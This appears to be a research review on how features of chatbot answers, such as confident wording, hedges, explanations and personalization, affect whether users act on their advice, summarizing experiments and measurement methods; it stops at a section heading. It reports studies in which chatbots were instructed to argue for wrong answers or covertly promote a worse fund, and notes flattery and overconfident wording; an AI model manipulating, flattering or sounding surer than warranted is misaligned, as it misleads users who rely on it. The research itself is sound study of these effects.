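# What properties of a language model make users more likely to act on its advice

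## What counts as acting on advice, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through conversation. Many people ask chatbots for help with practical and personal problems as well as factual questions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data in which up to a fifth of users regularly ask for personal advice. Chatbots can give the same recommendation in different ways. They may sound certain or hedge, list steps or offer general reflections, or open with praise. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study which of these differences change what the user does next.

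Developers set much of a chatbot's manner in post-training, which follows the model's initial training on large amounts of text and often includes training on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer longer answers, for example, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) think this is probably why chatbots explain their answers without being asked.

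Uptake is the extent to which a person does, or decides to do, what the advice recommended. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave a job she dislikes, and it recommends that she first ask her manager for a transfer. A firm decision to ask him counts as uptake, though actually asking him is much better evidence. Liking the answer, trusting the chatbot (being willing to depend on it), and changing her mind about leaving without deciding to act do not count. Any of these responses can happen without the others.

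Influence, unlike uptake, is how much talking to a model changes a person's beliefs or actions, compared with not talking to it. If the woman would have asked for a transfer anyway, uptake is complete but the model had no influence on her action. Measuring influence therefore requires a comparison group, ideally one assigned at random.

Trust is the easiest of these to measure, because it only takes a questionnaire, but it is a weak guide to the others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five hard reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of them still adopted the chatbot's answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they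 would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may also have to rely on a system they distrust.

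Changing someone's mind also doesn't guarantee that they will act. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. What people learned from the conversation was associated with attitude change, but not strongly with signing.

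### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists studied advice-taking long before chatbots existed, and most of them used one design. A person (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice from an adviser, and then answers again. Because the researcher has an answer from before the advice and one from after it, the difference between them gives a measure of how far the advice moved the person. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

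weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person estimates that a city grant program will attract 100 applications, an adviser says 160, and the person settles on 130. The person has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Staying at 100 would give 0, and moving to 160 would give 1. People usually cover less than half the distance. Across the 129 datasets and 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, estimates moved 32% of the distance when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

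The formula fails in some ordinary situations. If the first estimate and the advice are both 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advice is 102 and the person ends at 106, the weight is 3, although the estimate has changed by only 6. If the advice is 160, a person who overshoots it and ends at 175 has a weight of 1.25, and one who moves away from it to 85 has a weight of −0.25. Researchers commonly discard rounds in which the advice is too close to the first estimate, and many change remaining weights below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

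How they then average the rounds can matter more than any of this. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who received numbers that the researchers had fixed in advance and labeled as coming from a city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging the weights person by person gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds at once gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The city's AI comes last by one method and first by the other, on the same data. (The differences are small next to the uncertainty in both cases, so neither ranking deserves much faith.)

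The two results differ because the single fit counts each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. Suppose the advice is 10 units away in one round and the person ignores it, and 100 units away in another and the person moves 70 units toward it. The plain average of the two weights is 0.35, while the single fit gives 0.69. When a paper reports one weight of advice, it is therefore worth checking which method it used.

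An average can also fail to match any individual's response. The mean is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or if half the people ignore it and half adopt it fully. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-adviser studies and distinguished between declining advice, adopting it fully and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

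The weight of advice is undefined or unstable when advice agrees with what the person already thought, but dropping these cases can miss an effect of the advice. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that when a good adviser largely agreed with people, their estimates hardly moved but their confidence rose significantly. This can do harm, because people are typically overconfident already. A woman who has half decided to resign may be much more likely to hand in her notice if a chatbot agrees with her, yet a measure of how far her answer moved would show no change.

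All of this concerns people who can already see the advice. An adviser's total effect depends on how often people consult it as well as how much weight they give its advice. In other rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see what the personal AI recommended. They obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten.

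### Choices, intentions, reports and money

For decisions that aren't numerical, such as whether to leave a job, researchers usually count how often people switch from their first choice to the one the adviser recommends. This measure is informative only when the two differ. In a trial with ten students before the main experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed their decision when the advice matched their first choice, so the researchers showed advice only when it differed. Leaving out matching advice saves effort but misses the rise in confidence that Soll and colleagues observed.

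Some people would switch answers even if the advice were useless, because people who are guessing change their guesses. Jones and colleagues correct for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain should never switch by chance, and someone with no confidence should switch half the time. The researchers chose a fifth question on which each student was unsure, so the baseline averaged about 40%. The share of students who followed a chatbot after it had made four errors, 61%, is still well above that baseline.

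A simpler method, used by Kim and colleagues, skips the first answer and counts how often the final answer matches the advice. It is quick, and people see the advice at the start, as they would in ordinary use. But it cannot distinguish people who followed the advice from people who would have given the same answer without it.

When a decision takes days or weeks, researchers often have to rely on what people report. Luettgau and colleagues asked people immediately after a conversation about health, work or relationships whether they intended to follow the advice, then asked two to three weeks later whether they had. Intention predicted reported follow-through. Once the analysis accounted for intention, people's ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction, which is a reason to be careful with satisfaction scores. Intention is also a limited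 measure, because stating it takes no effort and people do so before they meet any obstacles to following the advice.

The later reports may also be inaccurate. Three-quarters of the people who received personal advice said they had followed it, but nobody observed whether they had. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought would look good. People may also interpret "followed" differently. The woman who mentions to her manager in passing that she is a little bored might honestly say she followed the advice.

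Some studies observe what people do, so they don't have to rely on self-reports. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured how much money people actually gave to charity when an AI or canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked them to donate. Petition signatures can be counted in the same way. These measures are the most solid evidence of action available, but the actions are small, quick and chosen by the researchers, unlike a major decision such as resigning from a job.

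### Right advice and wrong advice

None of these measures shows whether people were right to follow the advice. High uptake of medical advice is good if the advice is correct but dangerous if it is wrong. Over-reliance means acting on wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Discrimination, the uptake of correct advice minus the uptake of wrong advice, measures whether people can tell the two apart.

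Two hypothetical chatbots answer questions with two options. Users of the first follow 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so discrimination is 10 points. Users of the second follow 70% and 30%, so discrimination is 40 points. If both chatbots are right half the time, the first group ends up correct on 55% of questions and the second on 70%. If both are right 80% of the time, the first group is correct on 76% and the second on 70%. The first group does better whenever both chatbots are right more than about 71% of the time. It is therefore hard to judge a chatbot from uptake alone, and higher discrimination does not always lead to more correct answers.

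Discrimination can be negative. When the chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave an answer with no explanation or sources, participants' final answers matched it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of −11 points. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers were therefore the ones that looked plausible, and many participants would presumably have given them without any help, so the negative result does not mean that people are drawn to false answers.

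If a person starts with the wrong answer, hears the same wrong answer from the adviser and keeps it, any study that looks only at the final answer will count this as over-reliance, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed address this by also using the first answer. They measure how many people who began wrong switched after receiving right advice, and how many who began right kept their answer after receiving wrong advice. These measures are better, but they exclude every case in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start.

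Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A researcher can establish whether the woman asked for a transfer, but whether she should have may be unclear even years later. This makes over-reliance and discrimination hard to apply to her case, and it is why most of the careful evidence on them comes from trivia, science and logic questions.

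### Sought advice and unsought persuasion

Persuasion is a change of attitude produced by a message meant to change it, whether or not the person went looking for advice, as the woman with the dull job did. In the usual persuasion experiment, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to a model that the researchers have instructed to change their view, and rate the statement again. The distinction between persuasion and advice matters because much of the evidence on how models differ comes from experiments of this kind. They are convenient because an attitude takes seconds to record and a researcher can put many models through the same procedure, which also makes the method attractive for measuring a model before release.

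The results do not carry over directly to advice. A person who asks for help has chosen the adviser and wants an answer, so they should be easier to influence than someone in a political argument whose mind is made up. But a chatbot instructed to persuade will push harder, and more selectively, than one trying to answer a question. There is no good general estimate of which effect is larger.

Several of the most useful experiments fall between studies of advice and studies of persuasion. Jones and colleagues told participants that they could question "an advisor", but told the model to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as it could and allowed it to state falsehoods. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended, and then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts.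 They measured persuasion as the shift in people's confidence in the experts' evaluation, and uptake as a change in the decision. Changing the assistant's style altered how much confidence shifted but had no detectable effect on decisions. Measuring only confidence would have suggested that style affected what people decided.

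## How often people act on a chatbot's advice

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, and had each of them talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants whether they had followed its advice, and about 95% responded. Among those who had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in a comparison group that had talked about hobbies.

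The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. One group discussed hobbies, and the other eight discussed a personal problem. Each of those eight groups had a different combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions emphasized safety, whether they asked for specific, concrete advice or general advice (actionability), and whether the model could see the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about the problem (personalization). Each setting was on for half of the people who discussed a problem, so one trial could test all three.

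Only personalization reliably raised the rate at which people acted on the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The 95% interval for that gain ran from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the model used the personal information to make its advice more feasible for each person. They also think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may draw on dozens of earlier conversations.

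The safety and actionability instructions had no detectable effect, alone or in combination, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. With about 970 people on each side of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 or 6 points, and a much lower chance of detecting 2 or 3. The actionability instruction may also have changed the conversations very little. An automated grader found advice in roughly 40% of the chatbot's messages about hobbies, and the share was about 52 points higher when people discussed a problem. Asking for concrete advice added only about 2 points more. GPT-4o apparently makes suggestions in nearly every message about a personal problem, whatever its instructions. (The grader counted suggestions without rating how concrete they were, so the instruction may have changed their content more than their number.)

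People also reported following advice on serious matters. Automated graders rated the stakes of each conversation's main suggestion by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they followed suggestions with high or very high stakes. People reported following advice most often for problems of intermediate severity, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe also said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely less on a chatbot when more is at stake. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the estimated relationship between stakes and following advice was slightly negative and its interval only just included zero. Most people had also brought fairly low-stakes issues.

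The trial's other findings about following advice are correlations. People reported following advice more often when a larger share of the chatbot's messages contained advice, when the advice surprised them, and when the chatbot flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users also reported following it more often. People who discussed health reported a higher rate (73.0%) than those who discussed careers (64.8%). Both rates are below the overall 75.6%, so they must come from a differently defined set of people.

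The researchers assigned none of these features at random, and users help shape their own conversations. Someone determined to change jobs may ask for more suggestions and then act on them, so the number of suggestions would predict action without having caused it. The result for flattery is especially tentative because it appeared only in an exploratory analysis that split the overall score for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment) into its parts. The overall score did not predict whether users followed the advice.

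### The 59.5% who followed advice about hobbies

The hobby group makes the 75.6% harder to interpret. Its members also received advice, since a chatbot discussing board games will often recommend one, and some surely tried the suggestion. Others may have reported following advice when they hadn't.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that nobody in the hobby group really followed any advice, so that 59.5% of people who do nothing will nonetheless say yes. Suppose also that people with a personal problem who did nothing said yes at the same rate. If f is the share of people with a problem who truly followed the advice, then:

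0.756 = f + 0.595 × (1 − f)

This gives an f of about 40%. Some people in the hobby group probably did follow the advice, so false reports would be rarer and the true figure would be between 40% and 75.6%. The calculation fails if false reports are more common for personal problems than for hobbies, which is possible because people may feel more pressure to say they have dealt with a serious problem.

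Even if participants did follow the advice, the chatbot may not have influenced them. Every participant in the advice groups who had a personal problem discussed it with the model, so we can't tell from the trial how many would have taken the same steps without the conversation. The 16-point gap between the two groups doesn't measure the chatbot's influence either, because they received different advice about different things. The personalization result is easier to interpret because the groups compared differed only in what the model knew about them.

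The well-being data are another reason to be careful with self-reports. Well-being improved more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who said they had not, but this was also true when the advice was about hobbies. One explanation Luettgau and colleagues consider is that some people believed the researchers expected them to follow the advice and feel better, and so reported both. On average, people who had discussed a problem were no better off after two to three weeks than people who had chatted about a hobby.

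### When advice convinces people but doesn't change what they do

In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), about 420 people decided how much real money to give to a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person, and the rest received no advice.

People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers, at an average of 5.6 out of 7 against 4.4. They also rated its advice as more convincing by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference. The chatbot shared facts about the charity and justified its recommendations more often than the humans did, and people said it had changed their minds slightly more. But average donations did not differ detectably between the three groups.

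This is compatible with three-quarters of people saying they followed GPT-4o's advice, because Luettgau and colleagues measured reported uptake, while Maier and colleagues measured influence. If a woman plans to give £20 and the chatbot tells her that £20 is a generous amount, she can follow its advice by giving what she had already planned to give. Something like this probably happened often. On questions such as whether the advice matched their initial opinion, people rated the chatbot 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the human advisers 4.8.

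The advisers also named an amount in only 142 of 294 conversations, so many people had no specific figure to follow. When the advisers did name one, some people may have raised their donation and others lowered it, which would leave the average unchanged. The kind of decision probably matters too, since someone with a sore back may have no idea what to try next, while most people have some sense of how much they are willing to give away.

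These results don't rule out an effect of chatbots on donations, because with groups of this size the experiment would often miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. When other researchers instructed an AI to ask for donations, it raised more real money than professional canvassers did.

### What people prefer and what they follow

Many people say they would rather get advice from a human, but how many depends on what they have seen. In research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI's response. The share was 53% in a group that saw the answers and knew which came from the AI, and 46% in a group that saw them without knowing. So some of the resistance is to the idea of AI advice more than to the advice itself.

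Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether a preference for human advice affects decisions about money. As Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, they ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, most of whom said beforehand that they would rather get financial advice from a human. Participants made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. Their choices determined real winnings and losses. Participants adjusted their investments about as far toward the AI's advice as toward the human's.

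*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an early account of the work, describes two experiments, probably among the three, in which 138 and 578 people made repeated investments. In the first, the average weight of advice was 0.43. The preference for humans was mild, at 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, so it is less surprising that it had little effect on average. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred.

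In one of the three experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them just as much, according to Antipov. Distrust may still matter outside the laboratory, where people who dislike chatbots can avoid asking them, because the experiments gave everyone advice. Musso and Kappes didn't test whether the recommendations were good, so they cannot say whether the skeptics should have resisted more.

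Other evidence on human and AI advisers is mixed. In three experiments with real money, Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that the 1,176 participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. But a meta-analysis in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found a strong "human superiority effect". The results from investment games may therefore not extend to every kind of advice.

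### Good and bad advice about funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured influence on a decision with a right answer. Their participants, whom they recruited online, first chose how much to invest in each of six periods and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing x units each time, the payout is proportional to:

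(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With 50 units, the first fund gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. With 100 units, the first gives 89.2 and the second gives more, at 91.2. The index affects both funds equally, so the same fund is better for a given investor however the market moves. Most people would struggle to tell which one without doing the arithmetic.

Some investors chose a fund alone, and others first consulted a chatbot or a human adviser. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, however, they instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund, and investors did not know this. Some investors saw the chatbot presented neutrally as an "AI advisor". Others learned that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus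 depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Each human adviser earned a commission if the investor chose the fund assigned to that adviser.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the percentage who did so after talking to each adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
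| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Human without financial training | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

The chatbot had a large influence in both directions, and disclosing the bank's interest did not detectably reduce it. The chatbot also influenced investors more than lay advisers did. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 investors talked to one.

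These figures also show that uptake can be misleading without a baseline. Investors followed the neutral chatbot 87.2% of the time when it promoted the better fund and 65.6% of the time when it promoted the worse one. This gap of about 22 points doesn't by itself show that they could tell good advice from bad. If the chatbot had had no influence, 63.7% would still have "followed" the good advice and 36.3% the bad, a gap of 27 points.

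A fairer measure counts only the investors whose choice the advice could have changed. Assuming that nobody chose a fund because the chatbot recommended the other one, the advice moved about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund to the better one, and 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better fund to the worse one. Investors resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but not enough to protect many of them.

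Bad advice from a chatbot had a large effect even on investors who usually chose well without advice. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot promoted the worse one. Among investors who put in less, only 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, and good advice from a chatbot raised that to between 74% and 86%.

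Greubel and colleagues then searched the transcripts for what gave the chatbot its advantage over humans. Investors sent similar numbers of messages to both kinds of adviser, and both made arguments mainly about fees. Differences in the types of argument and in several measures of language, such as how analytical or positive it was, did not explain the gap. A model also rated each conversation for persuasiveness, and in one analysis that rating accounted for most of the gap, reducing it from 12.2 points to 2.2. The rating doesn't identify what made the text persuasive, so the experiment leaves the role of style largely open.

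### Influence that people don't notice

Researchers can get a baseline without a no-advice group by randomizing what the chatbot recommends. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, did this. Fifty people with experience in causal inference used Claude to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative and made five decisions, including whether to keep an advisory program. A coin flip determined which option Claude favored each time, so participants who ignored its recommendations would have matched them about half the time, but the participants' actual choices matched 86% of the time.

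People chose an option 86% of the time when Claude favored it and 14% when Claude favored the alternative, a difference of about 72 points on the scale of the table's last column. When participants had already made up their minds and Claude suggested the other option, they switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, only 15% named the AI as an influence on their decisions, while 77% gave reasons that Claude had supplied. The participants knew nothing about farming, as Wright points out, and people with experience of the subject might have resisted more. Still, it would be unwise to measure a chatbot's influence by asking users whether it influenced them.

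Records of what people do with their own money avoid this problem, but they lack random assignment. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their trades on a US wealth management platform, and compared how investing changed as different people adopted the assistant at different times. She estimated that adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. But people choose when to start using an assistant, and someone who has just decided to diversify may be more likely to try one. The estimate is still some of the best evidence that chatbots affect consequential decisions outside experiments. The change is much smaller than in the fund experiment, where people made one unfamiliar choice minutes after the conversation.

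### The baseline for an effect of style

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot's answers warmer, and 78% of users then say they followed its advice. To learn whether warmth mattered, the developer would have to give other randomly chosen users the same advice in the original style. Going by the UK trial, about 75% of them would probably say they followed it too, so warmth would have added 3 percentage points. A third group given no advice would show whether either version changed what people did. If 70% of that group took the same steps anyway, most of the users who followed the advice would have taken those steps without the chatbot.

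Changing what a chatbot recommends can have far larger effects than this. In the fund experiment, switching the recommendation moved choices by 53 points, while presenting the chatbot as the bank's moved them by less than 3 in either direction. Personalization, which can change the substance of advice as well as its style, added 4 points in the UK trial. If wording alone has an effect of about that size on personal decisions, an experiment would need roughly 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of a few hundred people that finds no effect of tone on behavior could easily have missed one.

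## Confidence: how sure the answer sounds

A runner with a sore knee asks a chatbot what to do. It could answer "Rest it for two weeks" or "I'm not sure, but resting it for two weeks might help." Both answers give the same advice, but the second has lower expressed confidence, meaning its wording sounds less certain. An answer can sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

An answer can sound confident without a phrase like "I'm certain". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on statements with such a phrase. A developer therefore can't make a model's answers sound neutral by leaving these phrases out.

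### Wording, probability and accuracy

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model gives each option. For longer answers, they often ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods estimate the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see.

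A model's internal confidence can differ from how sure its answer sounds and from how likely the answer is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts a probability of 0.46 on option C and then explains why C is correct. A person who reads the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the correct answer is A.

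Calibration is the match between how certain answers sound and how often such answers are right. A related property, faithfulness, is the match between the wording and the model's internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each answer into separate claims, score how decisively the answer states each one, and compare that with the share of 20 repeated answers that support it:

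faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose an answer states two claims flatly, so each has a decisiveness of 1. All the repeated answers support the first claim, but only 40% support the second. The gaps between decisiveness and support are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so faithfulness is 0.7. Adding "possibly" to the second claim would raise the score, even if the claim is false. Across 16 models and ten sets of questions, Liu and colleagues found that models mostly failed to match their wording to their internal confidence, and that simply telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little.

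More recent models also have trouble turning probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and drug reactions, and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they did not reliably choose likelier-sounding phrases for higher probabilities. Giving them the key numbers directly did not solve this, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. Six of the nine were small open models, but the study also included the much larger GPT-5.4.

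### Why confidence passes for competence

Among people, confidence is often a reasonable sign of competence. People who know a subject well have fewer doubts to report, and those who bluff may lose their friends' trust if they are caught. Listeners who can't judge an answer themselves can still consider how confidently the speaker gives it.

People apply the same reasoning to chatbots. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked participants how they had used an AI's medical answers. One wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." When the AI hedged, most participants thought it had trouble with that particular question. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability, in which case they could infer little about the answer from the hedge.

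Inferring accuracy from confident wording fails when the two are only weakly related. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons this happens with chatbots. First, training on human ratings may reward explanations that sound convincing. Second, a model writes its answer piece by piece, so once it has named an option, it tends to continue with text that supports it.

Users also get little feedback on whether the advice was right. A runner's sore knee usually improves whether or not the advice was any good, so the runner may never learn that a confident answer was wrong. Even immediate feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, since most of the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues followed a chatbot they had just seen make four errors in a row.

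### Early experiments on wording

Researchers used models that are now old to establish that people rely more on answers that sound sure. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. Nobody relied on one that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 96% relied on one that began "I am certain it's". Reliance did not rise steadily between these extremes. "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52%, and "It's most likely" got 84%, the same as "I am sure it's". The listed percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

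Steyvers and colleagues used real model output and varied wording and length independently. Across their experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the main experiment, the researchers worded the answers to present the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and included a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

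For all three models, each step up in the certainty of the wording raised people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations raised it too, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

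People scored about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated how often the models were right. That error may be a different size in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly.

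Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings using only the cases in which the confidence of the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. People's estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth, and they were better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The wording could help people judge when to doubt the model, but it didn't help them choose another answer, and their own answers to the questions did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

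In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people were more likely to follow an AI's wrong recommendation when its stated confidence was too high than when it was appropriate.

### A hedge as a prompt to check

Sunnie Kim, who led the 2025 experiment on explanations described earlier, also led the experiment on hedging. The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and, unlike Steyvers and colleagues, let them look for answers in any source they liked. Most groups also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. In one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

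First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. People who had no AI answered slightly more questions correctly (74.2%), which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant compared with using no hedges.

An exploratory analysis looked at right and wrong advice separately. The table shows its results converted to uptake, which here means the percentage of final answers that matched the AI's.

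| Group and answer | Uptake of right advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5 | 67.0 | 21.5 |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 94.8 | 67.2 | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83.1 | 52.0 | 31.1 |

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. Hedges still reduced uptake of wrong advice more than right advice, probably because they led people to check, and checking puts people off wrong answers more often than right ones. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

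The experiment doesn't clearly show which kind of hedge lowers agreement more. Within the impersonal group, a hedge lowered agreement by 14 points. In the first-person group, the drop was 6 points and was not statistically significant. People in the first-person group also followed fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, so seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more careful with every answer. A developer would need a larger experiment to choose between the two phrasings.

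### Hedges in other languages

A hedge that works in English may work less well in another language. Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strongly certain phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its wording also followed each language's conventions. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak ones such as "I think", while in English 96% were moderate or strong.

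The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly certain phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in polite Japanese, so listeners may learn less from a hedge about the speaker's doubts.

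To estimate the risk of people relying on a wrong answer, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on phrases that express strong certainty by how often answers with such phrases were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was about 7.5% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions and people never saw the complete answers. It also covers only firmly worded answers, which made up at most 41% of the answers in Japanese, so it doesn't show that Japanese speakers act on more errors overall. GPT-4o's error rates are also weak evidence about current models. But a developer who tests hedges only in English could misjudge their effect in other languages.

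### Showing uncertainty with colors and scores

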